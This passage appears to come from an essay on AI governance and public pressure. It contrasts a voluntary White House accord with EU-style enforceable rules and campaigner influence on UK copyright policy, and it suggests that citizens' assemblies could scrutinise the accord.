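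Elections can put more pressure on politicians than public forums can, but few voters choose a candidate because of AI. Companies and investors follow the issue more closely, and in August 2025 a group of them launched Leading the Future, a campaign fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour lighter rules on AI. A citizens' assembly has no money to reward politicians who follow its advice.

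Well-organised people who feel strongly can still change a government's plans. The British government had wanted to let AI companies train their models on copyrighted work unless the owners opted out. Musicians, authors and publishers campaigned against this for more than a year. In March 2026 the government said it no longer preferred the plan, and it confirmed this in May, according to Wired-Gov's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026). The campaigners knew what they stood to lose, and some were famous. Many more people might suffer from a loss of control over advanced AI, but they are harder to organise.

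### Majority opinion and the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press reported that the companies had agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. According to The Irish Times' *‘AI Minister’ Niamh Smyth* (2026), Trump called the accord only "morally binding" and opposed legal regulation even though prominent company leaders had asked for it.

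Polls that year had found that most Americans thought AI was developing too fast and considered regulation urgent. The accord gives them part of what they wanted, since outside auditors might catch a danger that a company had missed. Public concern may even have persuaded the White House that it had to be seen to act. But people who wanted regulation presumably meant rules that a company could not abandon.

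No poll can show whether voters would accept the accord as a first step, because that depends on details few of them know. An assembly could study the accord and ask who chooses the auditors, who sees their reports, and what happens if a company ignores them. Congress could then put the answers into law.

Niamh Smyth, the Irish minister responsible for AI, told The Irish Times, "I don't think self-regulation is any regulation." Since August 2026, companies in the European Union have had to tell customers when they are dealing with an AI system, and the European Commission can fine companies that break the rules. A company that breaks the White House accord does not face a fine, though it risks embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.
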